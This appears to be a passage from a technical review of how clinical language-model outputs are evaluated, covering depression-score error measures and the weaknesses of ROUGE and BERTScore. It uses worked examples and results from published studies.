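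Choosing the system with the lowest MAE can mean choosing a worse screening tool. On 35 DAIC-WOZ interviews, Chen and Peng found that their uncorrected system had the highest MAE of the six systems (3.97) but the best agreement with the true screening result (kappa 0.68). Another system had a lower MAE (3.06) but weaker agreement (kappa 0.48). The sample is very small, and one of these two systems classified only two more people correctly than the other.

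Wu and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a larger set of artificial counselling sessions written by a language model. Their standard model had the lowest MAE, 3.84, but missed 71% of the sessions that should have screened positive. An older method with an MAE of 4.07 missed 59%. They then retrained their model with an extra penalty for estimates below 10 when the true score was 10 or more. The retrained model missed 42%, but false alarms rose from 11% to 27% of negative sessions and the MAE rose to 4.04. Many clinics would accept that trade for a first screen, although results on artificial conversations may not carry over to patients.

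Monitoring a patient over time depends on measuring change accurately. Clinicians generally regard a change of 5 points on the PHQ-9 as meaningful, which is not much more than the chatbot model's average error. If the model overrates the same person by 4 points every week, the change is still accurate, but errors that vary from week to week could easily create or hide a 5-point change. Tieleman and colleagues tested only one score per person, so their study doesn't show which kind of error the model makes.

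### Signed bias and the choice of model

The MAE discards the direction of errors, which matters a great deal at a cut-off. Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, measured this by creating 880 "raters", each combining one of 11 open-weight language models with a particular instruction wording, answer format, view of the conversation and scoring method. All of them rated the same 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews.

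The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variation in the scores, and stable differences between patients explained 10.5%. The rest came from the other choices and from interactions, for example when two models disagreed about which patients were more ill. Lin included some weak models and unusual instructions, which must have increased the raters' share of the variation. But the choice of model still explained 2.4 times as much variation as the patient did when Lin kept only the raters that answered with digits.

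Bias explained 91% of the variation between raters in the share of people they flagged. Near the middle of the range, raters flagged about 13 more people per 100 for each extra point of bias. This is partly true by definition, since raising all the scores pushes more of them over the cut-off. Typical versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B had almost the same ROC AUC, 0.81 and 0.80. But out of 100 people, 30 of whom should screen positive, Qwen would flag 24 and miss 14 of the 30, while Mistral would flag 80 and miss one.

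Some of the influential choices had no clinical meaning. For example, reversing the answer letters, so that A stood for "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points.

Lin repeated the main analysis on 86 new interviews and got similar results. The models had at most 21 billion parameters and gave their ratings without written reasoning, so the strongest current models may be more consistent. Clinicians did not rate the transcripts, and they might also have disagreed about many patients.

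Bias is easy to report alongside MAE. *ADAPTS* also applies a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the signed differences to check whether a model consistently overrates or underrates a symptom. But a bias near zero is not enough to show that a model's scores are accurate. System B has no bias, and SIGMA errs in opposite directions on mild and severe cases, so its errors largely offset each other.

### Agreement plots and calibration

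An agreement plot, or Bland–Altman plot, shows such patterns. Each patient is a point, with the average of the predicted and true scores on the horizontal axis and the difference between them on the vertical axis. Lines mark the bias and the limits of agreement, which lie 1.96 standard deviations of the differences above and below the bias and should contain about 95% of the differences. For system A, the limits are −12.2 and 0.2, and the points slope downwards because the error grows with severity. For system B, the limits are −12.4 and 12.4. A doctor could see from these limits that system B's estimate for an individual patient is useless, which is much harder to see from an MAE of 4.8.

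A system is well calibrated if patients given an estimate of 10 have true scores that average 10, and likewise for every other estimate. For SIGMA, the published correlation and standard deviations imply that true scores rise by about 0.9 points for each extra point predicted (0.78 × 6.4 / 5.5). Its predictions are therefore already close to the right spread, and stretching them would increase the squared error. This is easy to misjudge from a plot, because the predictions rise by only 0.67 points for each extra point of true severity, which looks like a milder version of system A's fault. A clinic worried about missed patients would do better to lower the cut-off and accept more false alarms. Tang and colleagues tried choosing a new cut-off on the development set and saw no improvement, but 56 people are too few to set one reliably.

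A correction can help when predictions are badly calibrated. Chen and Peng fitted one for each symptom, using the training and development interviews, and the MAE on the test set fell from 3.96 to 3.41. Accuracy at the cut-off rose from 80% to 84%, which means two more of the 56 people were classified correctly.

Lin tested how much a clinic could improve raters' results using only 40 local patients who had completed the questionnaire. Average accuracy rose from 61% to 75% when each rater's cut-off was adjusted to flag the same share of people as the questionnaire, and the chance that two raters would disagree about a patient fell from 40% to 20%. Fitting a straight line to the scores instead lowered disagreement to 16%, but left median recall at only 42%.

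A correction may also fail in a new setting. When Lin subtracted each rater's bias on the original interviews from its scores on the new ones, the median share flagged fell from 51% to 23%, below the 34% that should have screened positive. The adjusted cut-offs transferred better and flagged 37%.

These adjustments do little when raters rank patients differently. When Lin had every rater with a reasonable AUC select the same number of people, about 30% of the people on one rater's list were missing from another's.

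## ROUGE and BERTScore: how they are computed and what they miss

A clinical note has no single correct version, because clinicians can write the same note in many acceptable ways. To score a summary or note automatically, evaluators usually compare its wording with a reference text that a clinician wrote. ROUGE counts the words and word sequences that the two texts share. BERTScore uses a language model to measure how similar their words are, so it can also give credit for synonyms. Because both metrics measure only resemblance to the reference, a false sentence can score well if its wording is close to the reference.

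### How ROUGE works

ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between.

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | shared words / words in the output | shared words / words in the reference |
| ROUGE-2 | shared word pairs / word pairs in the output | shared word pairs / word pairs in the reference |
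| ROUGE-L | length of the LCS / words in the output | length of the LCS / words in the reference |

Each has an F1, again the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A word that occurs three times in the output but once in the reference counts as shared only once.

Suppose a radiologist's report reads "No evidence of pulmonary embolism", meaning the scan shows no clot in the lung arteries, and a system writes "Evidence of pulmonary embolism". All four of the system's words are in the reference, so ROUGE-1 precision is 4/4, recall is 4/5 and F1 is 0.89. All three of its adjacent word pairs are among the reference's four, so ROUGE-2 precision is 3/3, recall is 3/4 and F1 is 0.86. The longest common subsequence (LCS) is four words long, so ROUGE-L equals ROUGE-1.

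The table gives the F1 scores of this output and three correct ones.

| Output | Correct? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of pulmonary embolism | No | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| No pulmonary embolism | Yes | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Pulmonary embolism: no evidence | Yes | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| PE was ruled out | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The false output scores at least as high as every correct output on all three metrics. "PE was ruled out" scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference, although a doctor would read it as the same result. BRIDGE's primary metric for summaries is the average of the three scores, which would give the false output 88 out of 100.

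ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L depend on word order, so they can catch some errors that ROUGE-1 misses. If the reference is "Left knee swollen, right knee normal" and the output swaps the two sides, ROUGE-1 is still 1.00 because the words are the same, while ROUGE-2 falls to 0.80 and ROUGE-L to 0.67. But they also penalise correct rewordings, such as "Pulmonary embolism: no evidence" when the reference is "No evidence of pulmonary embolism".

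Word order helps less with negation, because "no" is often far from the disease it negates. *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2019) gives this as a reason to distrust metrics based on sequences of up to four words. In "No focal consolidation, pleural effusion or pneumothorax", for example, five words separate "no" from "pneumothorax". A system that leaves out "no" reports three abnormalities the patient doesn't have, but it loses only one word pair, and its ROUGE-2 is still 0.91.

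Scores also depend on software settings, which papers often don't report. Some programs can drop very common words before counting, and lists of these words often include "no" and "of". Without those two words, the reference and the false sentence about embolism are identical, so ROUGE-1 is 1.00. Some programs replace punctuation with spaces, which turns "0.5 mg" into "0 5 mg". The output "warfarin 5 mg" then has a ROUGE-1 of 0.86 against the reference "warfarin 0.5 mg", compared with 0.67 if the program keeps "0.5" as one word.

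Papers also differ in whether they report precision, recall or F1. Olczak and colleagues give an example in which the reference is "Subtle impacted intertrochanteric hip fracture", a break near the top of the thigh bone. Putting "No" in front of this sentence still gives a ROUGE-L of 100 out of 100, while a sentence stating that a hip fracture is clearly apparent on the radiograph scores 40. They used recall, which doesn't penalize extra words such as "No". With F1, the scores would be 91 and 27, so the false sentence would still score far higher.

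Olczak and colleagues call the lower-scoring sentence clinically correct. This overstates its accuracy, because it omits the type of fracture and "clearly apparent" contradicts "subtle", but the sentence would not lead a doctor to send home a patient with a broken hip. They recommend that papers state which form of ROUGE-L they use and that a person check the text for clinical correctness. Recall alone is an especially poor choice for long documents, because a system could score nearly 100% by copying out the patient's whole chart.

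### How BERTScore works

BERTScore replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. The calculation has five steps:

1. Split both texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. Use an encoder, a language model that represents text as numbers, to produce a vector for each token. The vector depends on the surrounding words, so "cold" has different vectors in "cold hands" and "caught a cold".
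3. Compute the cosine similarity between every output token and every reference token. For vectors x and y, this is x · y / (|x| × |y|), which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
4. For each output token, keep only its highest similarity to any reference token. The average of these values is the precision.
5. For each reference token, keep only its highest similarity to any output token. The average of these values is the recall.

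Let s(i, j) be the similarity between output token i and reference token j, with m output tokens and n reference tokens. The formulas, as given in *Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation* (2025), a study of wildfire smoke that used the metric, are:

- Precision = (1/m) × the sum over i of the largest s(i, j) for any j
- Recall = (1/n) × the sum over j of the largest s(i, j) for any i
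- F1 = the harmonic mean of the two

For example, suppose the reference is "severe headache" and the output is "bad headache today". The similarities below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Output token | Similarity to "severe" | Similarity to "headache" | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| headache | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| today | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Precision is (0.8 + 0.9 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.70. The best matches for the two reference tokens are 0.8 and 0.9, so recall is 0.85 and F1 is 0.77. ROUGE-1 F1 would be 0.40, because only "headache" matches exactly.

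Evaluators can also give rare words more weight. The weight of a token is −log(share of the reference texts that contain it), and weighted averages replace the plain ones. A drug name that occurs in 1 of 100 reference notes then counts for much more than "the", so getting it wrong lowers the score more than it would with plain averages. But "no" occurs in nearly every clinical note, so its weight is close to zero and leaving it out lowers the score less.

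BERTScore can also be rescaled, because even unrelated sentences often have a fairly high raw score. If b is the average score of randomly paired sentences, the rescaled score is (raw score − b) / (1 − b). With a b of 0.85, a raw score of 0.94 becomes 0.60. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read but cannot change how systems rank if b is the same for all of them.

*BERTScore* (2019), the paper that introduced the metric, recommends the RoBERTa-large encoder for English text but reports that no configuration was clearly better than all others. A BERTScore is therefore hard to interpret unless a paper that uses it reports the encoder, the weighting and whether the scores are rescaled.

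### Why dangerous errors cost so little

Averaging is part of the reason. Suppose one token in a 300-token note is wrong, and its best match has a similarity of 0.8 instead of 1. If nothing else changes, the average falls by 0.2 / 300, which is less than 0.001. ROUGE has the same problem, since leaving one "no" out of a 300-word note lowers ROUGE-1 by about 0.002.

The encoders BERTScore uses learn largely by predicting hidden words from the words around them, so words that fit the same gap tend to have similar vectors. "Left" and "right" both fit "pain in the ___ knee", and "warfarin" and "apixaban" both fit "takes ___ for atrial fibrillation". The same applies to "increased" and "decreased", or to 5 mg and 10 mg. BERTScore therefore tends to rate such pairs as similar, even though confusing them can harm a patient.

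BERTScore also lets each token match any token in the other text. If a note swaps the doses of two drugs, each number still has an identical counterpart a few words away. A token's vector changes somewhat with the surrounding words, so the swap lowers the score a little, and "embolism" has a slightly different vector after "no". But these differences are usually small and have little effect on the average over all tokens.

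In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) measured how much such errors lower the scores. They work for Suki AI, which makes software for writing clinical notes. They took 40 reference notes from ACI-Bench, a public collection of doctor–patient conversations with notes, and scored altered versions against the originals. Each altered note contained one planted defect and was otherwise unchanged. An unaltered note would score 1, so the table shows how much each defect lowered the score.

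| Planted defect | Fall in ROUGE-1 | Fall in BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's sex swapped | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Current problem described as "history of" | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Qualifying phrase deleted | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Sentence moved from the assessment and plan to the history | 0.000 | 0.017 |
| Normal examination finding invented | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| Main complaint rewritten as a long narrative | 0.030 | 0.023 |

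The wordy complaint lowered the score about twice as much as an invented examination finding did. Wordiness is a fault of style, but the invented finding is much more serious because a later doctor may rely on an examination that nobody performed. For comparison, deleting 15% of the words at random lowered ROUGE-1 by 0.081.

In practice these falls would be even harder to notice, because a system's note differs from the reference in hundreds of harmless ways that already lower its score. A fall of 0.016 is easily lost among those differences. If one system invented an examination finding in every note and another never did, their average scores might differ by only one or two hundredths, and a slightly different writing style could reverse their ranking.

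BERTScore can also miss errors late in long notes, because many of the encoders it uses accept at most 512 tokens and the software normally ignores the rest. Clinical notes often end with the assessment and plan, so a wrong dose there might not affect the score. The notes that Gupta and colleagues used average 47 sentences, so many probably exceeded the default encoder's limit, which may explain some of the small falls in BERTScore. Scoring each section separately would avoid most of this problem.

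Raw BERTScores also tend to fall within a narrow range. Cosine similarity can run from −1 to 1, but an encoder's vectors often point in similar directions, and keeping only the best match for each token raises the average further. The headings and stock phrases that clinical texts share raise it too. A difference of 0.01 between two systems could therefore reflect many serious errors or none.

### Clinical encoders as a remedy

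One way to improve BERTScore is to use an encoder trained on clinical text. Its training data is more likely to include "PE" for pulmonary embolism and "SOB" for shortness of breath, so the metric should score more correct paraphrases as matches.

Aksoy, Sharoff and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond images*, used both a general encoder and Bio-ClinicalBERT, which was trained on biomedical text and clinical notes. They built a system that writes chest X-ray reports and tested whether it improved when given other patient information along with the image. The table gives the BERTScore F1 of five versions of the system on the same test set of 1,173 cases.

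| Information given to the system | General encoder | Bio-ClinicalBERT |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 0.192 | 0.787 |
| X-ray and oxygen saturation | 0.199 | 0.789 |
| X-ray, symptoms and diagnoses | 0.181 | 0.784 |
| X-ray, selected vital signs, urgency and gender | 0.198 | 0.786 |
| All of the available information | 0.218 | 0.794 |

The same reports get a BERTScore of about 0.2 with the general encoder and 0.8 with the clinical one, most likely because only the general scores are rescaled. Depending on which scores they saw, a reader could easily conclude that the reports were terrible or rather good.

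The versions rank in nearly the same order with both encoders. The version with all the information scores highest, and the version with symptoms and diagnoses scores lowest. Only two versions in the middle swap places, and their Bio-ClinicalBERT scores differ by 0.001. The gap between the best and worst versions is also smaller with Bio-ClinicalBERT, at 0.010 compared with 0.037 for the general encoder.

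The version that scored highest with both encoders still made errors that matter to a radiologist. In the published examples, it invented surgical clips, missed a partly collapsed lung lobe and described moderate enlargement of the heart as mild. Aksoy and colleagues had a radiologist rate 158 of the system's reports but did not publish ratings for each version, so their results don't show whether the clinical encoder was better than the general one at identifying the more accurate version.

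A clinical encoder is unlikely to solve the problem of missed dangerous errors, because it learns the same way as a general one. "Left" and "right" appear in similar contexts in clinical notes, as they do elsewhere. More clinical training could even bring the vectors of two anticoagulants closer together, since doctors prescribe them for the same conditions. A direct test would be to write two versions of each reference sentence, a correct rewording and a near copy with a dangerous error, and count how often the correct one scores higher. ROUGE would usually fail this test, as it does on the embolism example, so a clinical encoder that passed would be a real improvement.

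### Using BERTScore to judge whether answers are correct

Some researchers count an answer as correct if its BERTScore is above a chosen threshold. Rajaganapathy, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Synoptic reporting by summarizing cancer pathology reports using large language models*, did this with 7,774 reports from the Mayo Clinic. Their system uses a pathologist's free-text report to fill in a form with up to 22 fields, such as tumour size, the side of the body and whether the cancer has spread to distant organs. The reference is the form a pathologist completed.

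They had good reason to avoid exact matching, which would mark "Invasive adenocarcinoma" as wrong if the reference said "Adenocarcinoma is invasive". They also checked their metric by hand, which many studies do not. They judged the answers for 100 reports in each field as right or wrong, found a correlation of 0.64 between these judgements and the BERTScores, and chose a score of 0.85 as the threshold for a right answer. By this standard, their best model, a version of Meta's Llama 2 that they had trained on the task, was right 77% of the time on average.

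The study also shows that the scores can mislead without such a check. Rajaganapathy and colleagues concluded that the models did not produce accurate reports before training on pathology reports, although a reader might take their BERTScores of 0.61 to 0.70 to mean that about two-thirds of the answers were right. After training, the Llama 2 model had a median score of 1.00, but nearly a quarter of its answers were wrong. The median shows that at least half the answers matched the reference almost perfectly, but it does not reflect how poor the worst ones were.

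A single BERTScore threshold for every field is hard to justify. Many answers are only a word or two long, so the score depends almost entirely on the similarity the encoder assigns to those words. If "left" and "right" have a similarity above the 0.85 threshold, a tumour recorded on the wrong side will be counted as correct. The same threshold may reject a good paraphrase of a surgical procedure. Exact matching would be safer for fields with a fixed list of answers, as would comparing exact values for tumour size. BERTScore could then be kept for fields where the wording varies.

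For fields with a fixed list of answers, balanced accuracy (the average recall across the possible answers) ranged from 51% to 98%, while the average BERTScore was above 0.8 in every field. Some of the low figures may come from rare answers with few test cases, but a hospital would still want to know which fields scored low.

Even if the threshold gives the right overall accuracy, it may misclassify individual answers, because wrong answers counted as right and right answers counted as wrong cancel out in the total. A pathologist therefore can't use it to decide which completed forms don't need checking.

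The 0.85 threshold also has no meaning outside this study, because it depends on the encoder, the rescaling and the length of the answers. Judged by their average scores, the X-ray reports by Aksoy and colleagues would all fall below it with either encoder. Anyone using a threshold needs to set it with human judgements of their own texts and then check it on a separate sample.

### A withdrawn claim

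High scores can also lead researchers to claim too much. In part of *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* (Alshamlan, 2026), a small language model turned a list of findings, such as the type and location of a tumour, into the impression, the short conclusion of a radiology report. On 141 test cases, its BERTScore F1 was 0.951 and its ROUGE-1 was 0.686. An earlier version of the paper concluded that basing the text on structured findings produced clinically coherent impressions. The published version acknowledges that this claimed too much and withdraws the conclusion.

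The main reason was that Alshamlan had nothing to compare the score with. The study did not test the model before training, a fixed template filled in with the findings, or a system that wrote impressions without the structured findings. The task was also very easy to score well on, because the reference impressions were short, followed a pattern and came from the same annotations as the input. The model mostly had to rearrange information it already had, and a simple template might have scored 0.95 too.

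Alshamlan was also suspicious because the score was higher than the 0.805 another team had reported for a larger model trained on 21,152 real hospital reports, compared with 487 cases here. This comparison is weaker evidence than the missing baselines, because BERTScores from different texts, encoders and settings aren't comparable.

During development, the team noticed that the model sometimes gave tumour sizes in millimetres or centimetres, although the software supplying the findings had measured only in pixels. Nobody counted how often this happened. An invented measurement adds only a few tokens to an impression, so the average score can still be very high, but a doctor might use the measurement to decide whether a tumour has grown since the last scan.

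Scoring each output against a different patient's reference would have provided a useful baseline with little extra work. If those scores average 0.93, a score of 0.95 against the correct reference mainly shows that the system has learned what impressions usually sound like. Rescaling BERTScore serves a similar purpose, but its usual baseline comes from general text, where random pairs of sentences have much less in common than two brain scan reports.

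### Errors in the reference notes

ROUGE and BERTScore both rely on the reference being a good answer. Even a perfect reference is only one of many good answers, since two clinicians documenting the same visit will write noticeably different notes. Several references per patient would reduce this problem, but evaluators generally have only one.

ROUGE scores can be low even for summaries written by doctors when the summaries are compared with the source record instead of a reference. Landes, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Meaning Representation for Hospital Discharge Summarization*, compared doctors' discharge summaries with the earlier notes from the same hospital stay. ROUGE-1 was 28%, ROUGE-2 was 10% and ROUGE-L was 12%. They concluded that human evaluation was more appropriate for such documents.

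The scores are low largely because the notes are much longer than the summaries. If the notes are ten times as long, a summary made up entirely of words copied from them would have a precision of 100% but a recall of only 10%, and so an F1 of 18%. The result is therefore little evidence of how well ROUGE works when the two texts are of similar length. It does show that word overlap with the source is a poor test of a summary, because a summary is meant to leave out most of the source.

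Evaluators therefore still rely on reference notes, and recent reviews have found many errors in them. Gupta and colleagues had clinicians compare 40 ACI-Bench notes with the conversations, sentence by sentence and fact by fact. All 40 notes inappropriately left out at least one fact that the patient and doctor had discussed, and 32 contained at least one hallucination. The clinicians found that 368 of 2,062 facts were missing and 102 of 1,878 sentences had unsupported content. One note describes tenderness in the left wrist of a patient who had come in with pain in the right arm.

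The number of hallucinations is uncertain. The clinicians first marked 44 sentences as hallucinations, without seeing any software's verdicts. The count rose to 102 after an adjudicator, who could see a language-model judge's answers, reviewed every disagreement between the clinicians and the judge. The number of omissions changed much less, from 334 to 368. When another clinician independently reviewed ten of the notes, agreement on individual items was moderate for hallucinations (kappa 0.41) and better for omissions (0.61).

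Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report a larger audit in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They needed reliable notes to test language-model judges, so they first checked the clinicians' reference notes in two public collections against the transcripts. The audit covered 53 notes from PriMock57, a set of mock primary care consultations, and 45 from ACI-Bench. It found material discrepancies in all 98 notes, even under instructions not to penalise valid paraphrases. The average was 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench.

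The PriMock57 notes had 1,030 discrepancies, including minor ones, and 574 of them were missing facts. The audit graded 345 discrepancies as critical, or between six and seven per note. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark is stricter than good clinical practice, because a doctor can reasonably leave parts of a conversation out of a concise note. The severity grades are also open to dispute. When two language models graded the importance of facts without written criteria, their agreement was barely better than chance (kappa 0.18), though agreement between graders rose to 0.66 with a written rubric. But even if most of the discrepancies were harmless, these notes would be a poor standard for measuring small differences between systems.

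ROUGE and BERTScore tend to reward a system for reproducing the errors in a reference. If the reference omits a penicillin allergy that the patient mentioned, a system that records the allergy scores lower on precision than one that also omits it. The audit also found notes in which a doctor's tentative remark became a firm diagnosis. In one consultation the doctor said "i think you've got a little contusion", and the reference note recorded the bruise as definite. A system that wrote "possible contusion" would be closer to what the doctor said but would match the reference less well than one that wrote "contusion".

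## How far ROUGE and BERTScore agree with clinicians

Tests with planted errors show that ROUGE and BERTScore can miss serious mistakes, but a hospital also needs to know whether the scores track clinicians' judgements of ordinary notes. Published correlations between the two range from near zero to about 0.85. Much of that spread comes from differences in study design.

A clinician agreement study compares a metric's scores with clinicians' ratings or error counts. Researchers collect outputs from one or more systems, usually with a reference for each. Clinicians count the omissions and hallucinations in each output or rate its quality, ideally without knowing who or what wrote it. The researchers then compute the metric on the same outputs and correlate its scores with the clinicians' ratings or counts. A good metric has a correlation near 1 with quality ratings and near −1 with error counts.

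Most studies use Pearson or Spearman correlation. Some use Kendall's tau, which is calculated from every pair of items. If there are no ties, tau is the share of pairs that the metric and the clinicians put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.56 means they order 78% of pairs the same way.

### Text by text or system by system

A text-level correlation treats every note as a separate point. A system-level correlation averages each system's scores and then correlates the averages. In this invented example, three systems each write notes for the same three patients.

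| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric scores | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 |
| Clinician's ratings (1 to 5) | 3, 2, 1 | 4, 3, 2 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Average metric score | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Average rating | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The correlation between metric scores and clinician ratings is 1.00 at the system level, 0 across the nine notes, and −1.00 within each system, where the note with the highest metric score is the one the clinician rated lowest. A hospital could use this metric to choose system C, but not to decide which of system C's notes need checking.

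Real results are less extreme, but averaging over many notes usually improves agreement with clinicians. A single note's score depends partly on chance, such as whether the reference uses "dyspnoea" or "shortness of breath", and these effects largely cancel out over a hundred notes. Systems can also differ so much in quality that even a crude metric separates the good from the bad.

System-level correlations are unreliable when there are few systems. *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* reports average expert ratings and metric scores for six models that summarised patients' records. These averages imply a correlation above 0.99 between BERTScore and the experts' ratings of relevance. The paper still considers automatic metrics poorly suited to the task, because there were no ideal summaries and the metrics had to compare each summary with the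 source record. That caution is reasonable, since six averages cannot show whether BERTScore can identify a bad summary.

### Twenty-one metrics on seven datasets

The most detailed study of metrics for clinical notes is by Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation*. For three of its datasets, annotators with medical backgrounds broke each output and each reference into single facts and counted the errors:

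- Omission rate = omitted facts / facts in the reference
- Hallucination rate = hallucinated facts / facts in the output

MTS-DIALOG contains short note sections based on doctor-patient conversations, MEDIQA-RRS contains summaries of radiology reports, and CONSULT-FACTS contains full consultation notes. The other four datasets contain single sections of notes from the same private collection as CONSULT-FACTS. In these four, annotators highlighted wrong phrases and marked where information was missing, and the team divided the counts by the number of words.

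The table gives the correlations for ROUGE-1 recall, the share of the reference's words that also appear in the output.

| Dataset | Outputs | Average words, output / reference | Correlation with omissions | Correlation with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTS-DIALOG | 400 | 15 / 36 | −0.60 | 0.02 |
| MEDIQA-RRS | 182 | 18 / 28 | −0.74 | −0.22 |
| CONSULT-FACTS | 54 | 203 / 214 | −0.84 | −0.39 |
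| Consultation notes: history | 3,397 | 333 / 336 | −0.18 | −0.20 |
| Consultation notes: assessment | 3,141 | 149 / 177 | −0.21 | −0.33 |
| Consultation notes: examination | 2,144 | 163 / 137 | −0.15 | −0.19 |
| Consultation notes: results | 540 | 38 / 15 | −0.19 | −0.09 |

In the first three datasets, ROUGE-1 recall tracks omissions much better than hallucinations because it measures the share of reference words that appear in the output. A hallucination therefore lowers recall only if it replaces correct words. If the reference is "Cough for three days, no fever" and the output leaves out "no fever", recall falls to 4/6, or 0.67. If the output instead copies the reference and adds "and chest pain", recall stays at 1.00, although the patient may have no chest pain.

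Precision is the share of words in the generated text that also appear in the reference, and in the chest pain example it falls to 6/9. On CONSULT-FACTS, ROUGE-1 precision had a correlation of −0.73 with hallucinations and −0.46 with omissions. On MTS-DIALOG, the correlations were too weak to be of much use, at −0.16 and 0.06 respectively.

Output length probably explains part of the difference between datasets. On MTS-DIALOG, the outputs were less than half as long as the references, so recall depended heavily on how much the system wrote. A longer output covers more of the reference but also has room for more invented facts, which would keep the correlation between recall and hallucinations close to zero. On CONSULT-FACTS, the outputs were nearly as long as the references, so invented facts tended to displace correct ones and lower recall. The estimate of −0.39 is imprecise because it is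 based on only 54 notes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.60 to −0.14.

The correlation of −0.84 between recall and the omission rate is less impressive than it looks, because an output that leaves out a fact usually also leaves out the words that express it, which lowers recall.

The references for the consultation notes may also have helped, because people produced them by correcting drafts from summarisation models, which makes shared wording more likely. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* gives an idea of the size of this effect. Notes that physicians made by editing a model's draft had an average ROUGE-L of 0.83 against the draft, but only 0.69 against manual notes. Using the edited notes as references would favour systems that write like the drafting model.

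The four section datasets don't fit the pattern. Correlations with omissions were only about −0.2, and in three of the four, ROUGE-1 recall correlated slightly more strongly with hallucinations than with omissions. These notes come from the same collection as CONSULT-FACTS, so much of the difference is probably due to how errors were counted. Annotators who highlighted phrases, for example, could count a repeated error more than once. How good a metric appears can therefore depend as much on the task clinicians were given as on the metric itself.

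BERTScore recall performed much like ROUGE-1 recall. On MTS-DIALOG, its correlation was −0.71 with omissions and 0.02 with hallucinations. On CONSULT-FACTS, the correlations were −0.85 and −0.37. Ben Abacha's team also created new metrics, including MedBARTScore, which uses a language model to estimate how probable one text is given another and doubles the weight of medical words. MedBARTScore had the best average correlation with hallucinations across the seven datasets, but its −0.38 was only slightly better than ROUGE-1 precision's −0.35.

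Ben Abacha and colleagues are too generous in concluding that evaluators can rely on a small group of metrics, including ROUGE-1 recall and BERTScore recall, to judge generated notes. BERTScore recall had an average correlation of −0.19 with hallucinations, so it accounted for only about 4% of the variation in them. The team also chose the 21 metrics from more than 50 candidates, partly by their correlations on MTS-DIALOG and the consultation notes, so the published results on those datasets probably make the metrics look somewhat better than they are.

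### The Van Veen reader study

*Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023), an influential study from the GPT-4 era, found much weaker agreement. The study used automatic metrics to choose the best of eight models, GPT-4 with worked examples. Five radiologists then compared its summaries of radiology reports with summaries by medical experts, and five hospital doctors did the same for patients' questions and progress notes. They saw 100 cases per task without knowing which summary came from the model. They preferred the model's summary 36% of the time and the expert's 19% of the time, and otherwise rated the two as equal.

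*Clinical Text Summarization*, another version of the paper, reports correlations of only about 0.2 between the metrics and physicians' preferences. BERTScore and MEDCON, which compares the medical concepts in two texts, correlated most strongly with physicians' preferences on correctness, and BLEU correlated most strongly on completeness.

The correlation of 0.2 shows that when the model's summary was less similar to the expert's, the two were only slightly more likely to differ in quality. ROUGE and BERTScore measured only that similarity, so the researchers compared the scores with the size of each preference, whether it favored the model or the expert. The correlation therefore doesn't show how well the metrics identify the better summary.

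ROUGE scores the model's summary against the expert's, which matters because the experts' summaries were often the worse ones. Van Veen and colleagues found invented information in 12% of the experts' summaries and 5% of the model's. The model's summaries scored lower on ROUGE for leaving out what the experts had invented. ROUGE alone also could not have shown the study's main finding, because the reference gets a perfect score by definition, which no model can beat.

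### Newer results

Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, report stronger agreement between metrics and experts, but on the ranking of systems. Each of 28 systems answered 100 questions from patients about hospital stays, using excerpts from clinical notes. Three experts judged each of the 2,800 answers on whether it answered the question, used evidence from the note and used general medical knowledge.

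When experts judged whether systems answered the question, BERTScore's agreement with them reached a tau of up to 0.56 with clinicians' answers as references, and ROUGE-1's reached 0.44. At those values, BERTScore put about 78% of the pairs of systems in the same order as the experts, and ROUGE-1 about 72%. The 28 systems form 378 pairs, so BERTScore ordered more than 80 of them differently from the experts.

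The results were very different when the references were important sentences from the clinical note. BLEU had a tau of −0.39 for answering the question, so experts tended to rank systems lower when their wording was closer to the note. Many poor answers rephrased the note without addressing what the patient had asked. For use of evidence, however, BLEU against the note sentences had a tau of 0.31 to 0.44.

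Soni and Demner-Fushman present automatic ranking as a substitute for expert review, but their data suggest that using fewer expert judgements may also work. When they used one judgement per answer instead of three, the ranking had a tau of 0.96 with the full ranking. This is partly circular, because the full ranking includes the same judgements. Still, a hospital comparing a few systems might learn more from one clinician reading a sample of answers than from BERTScore.

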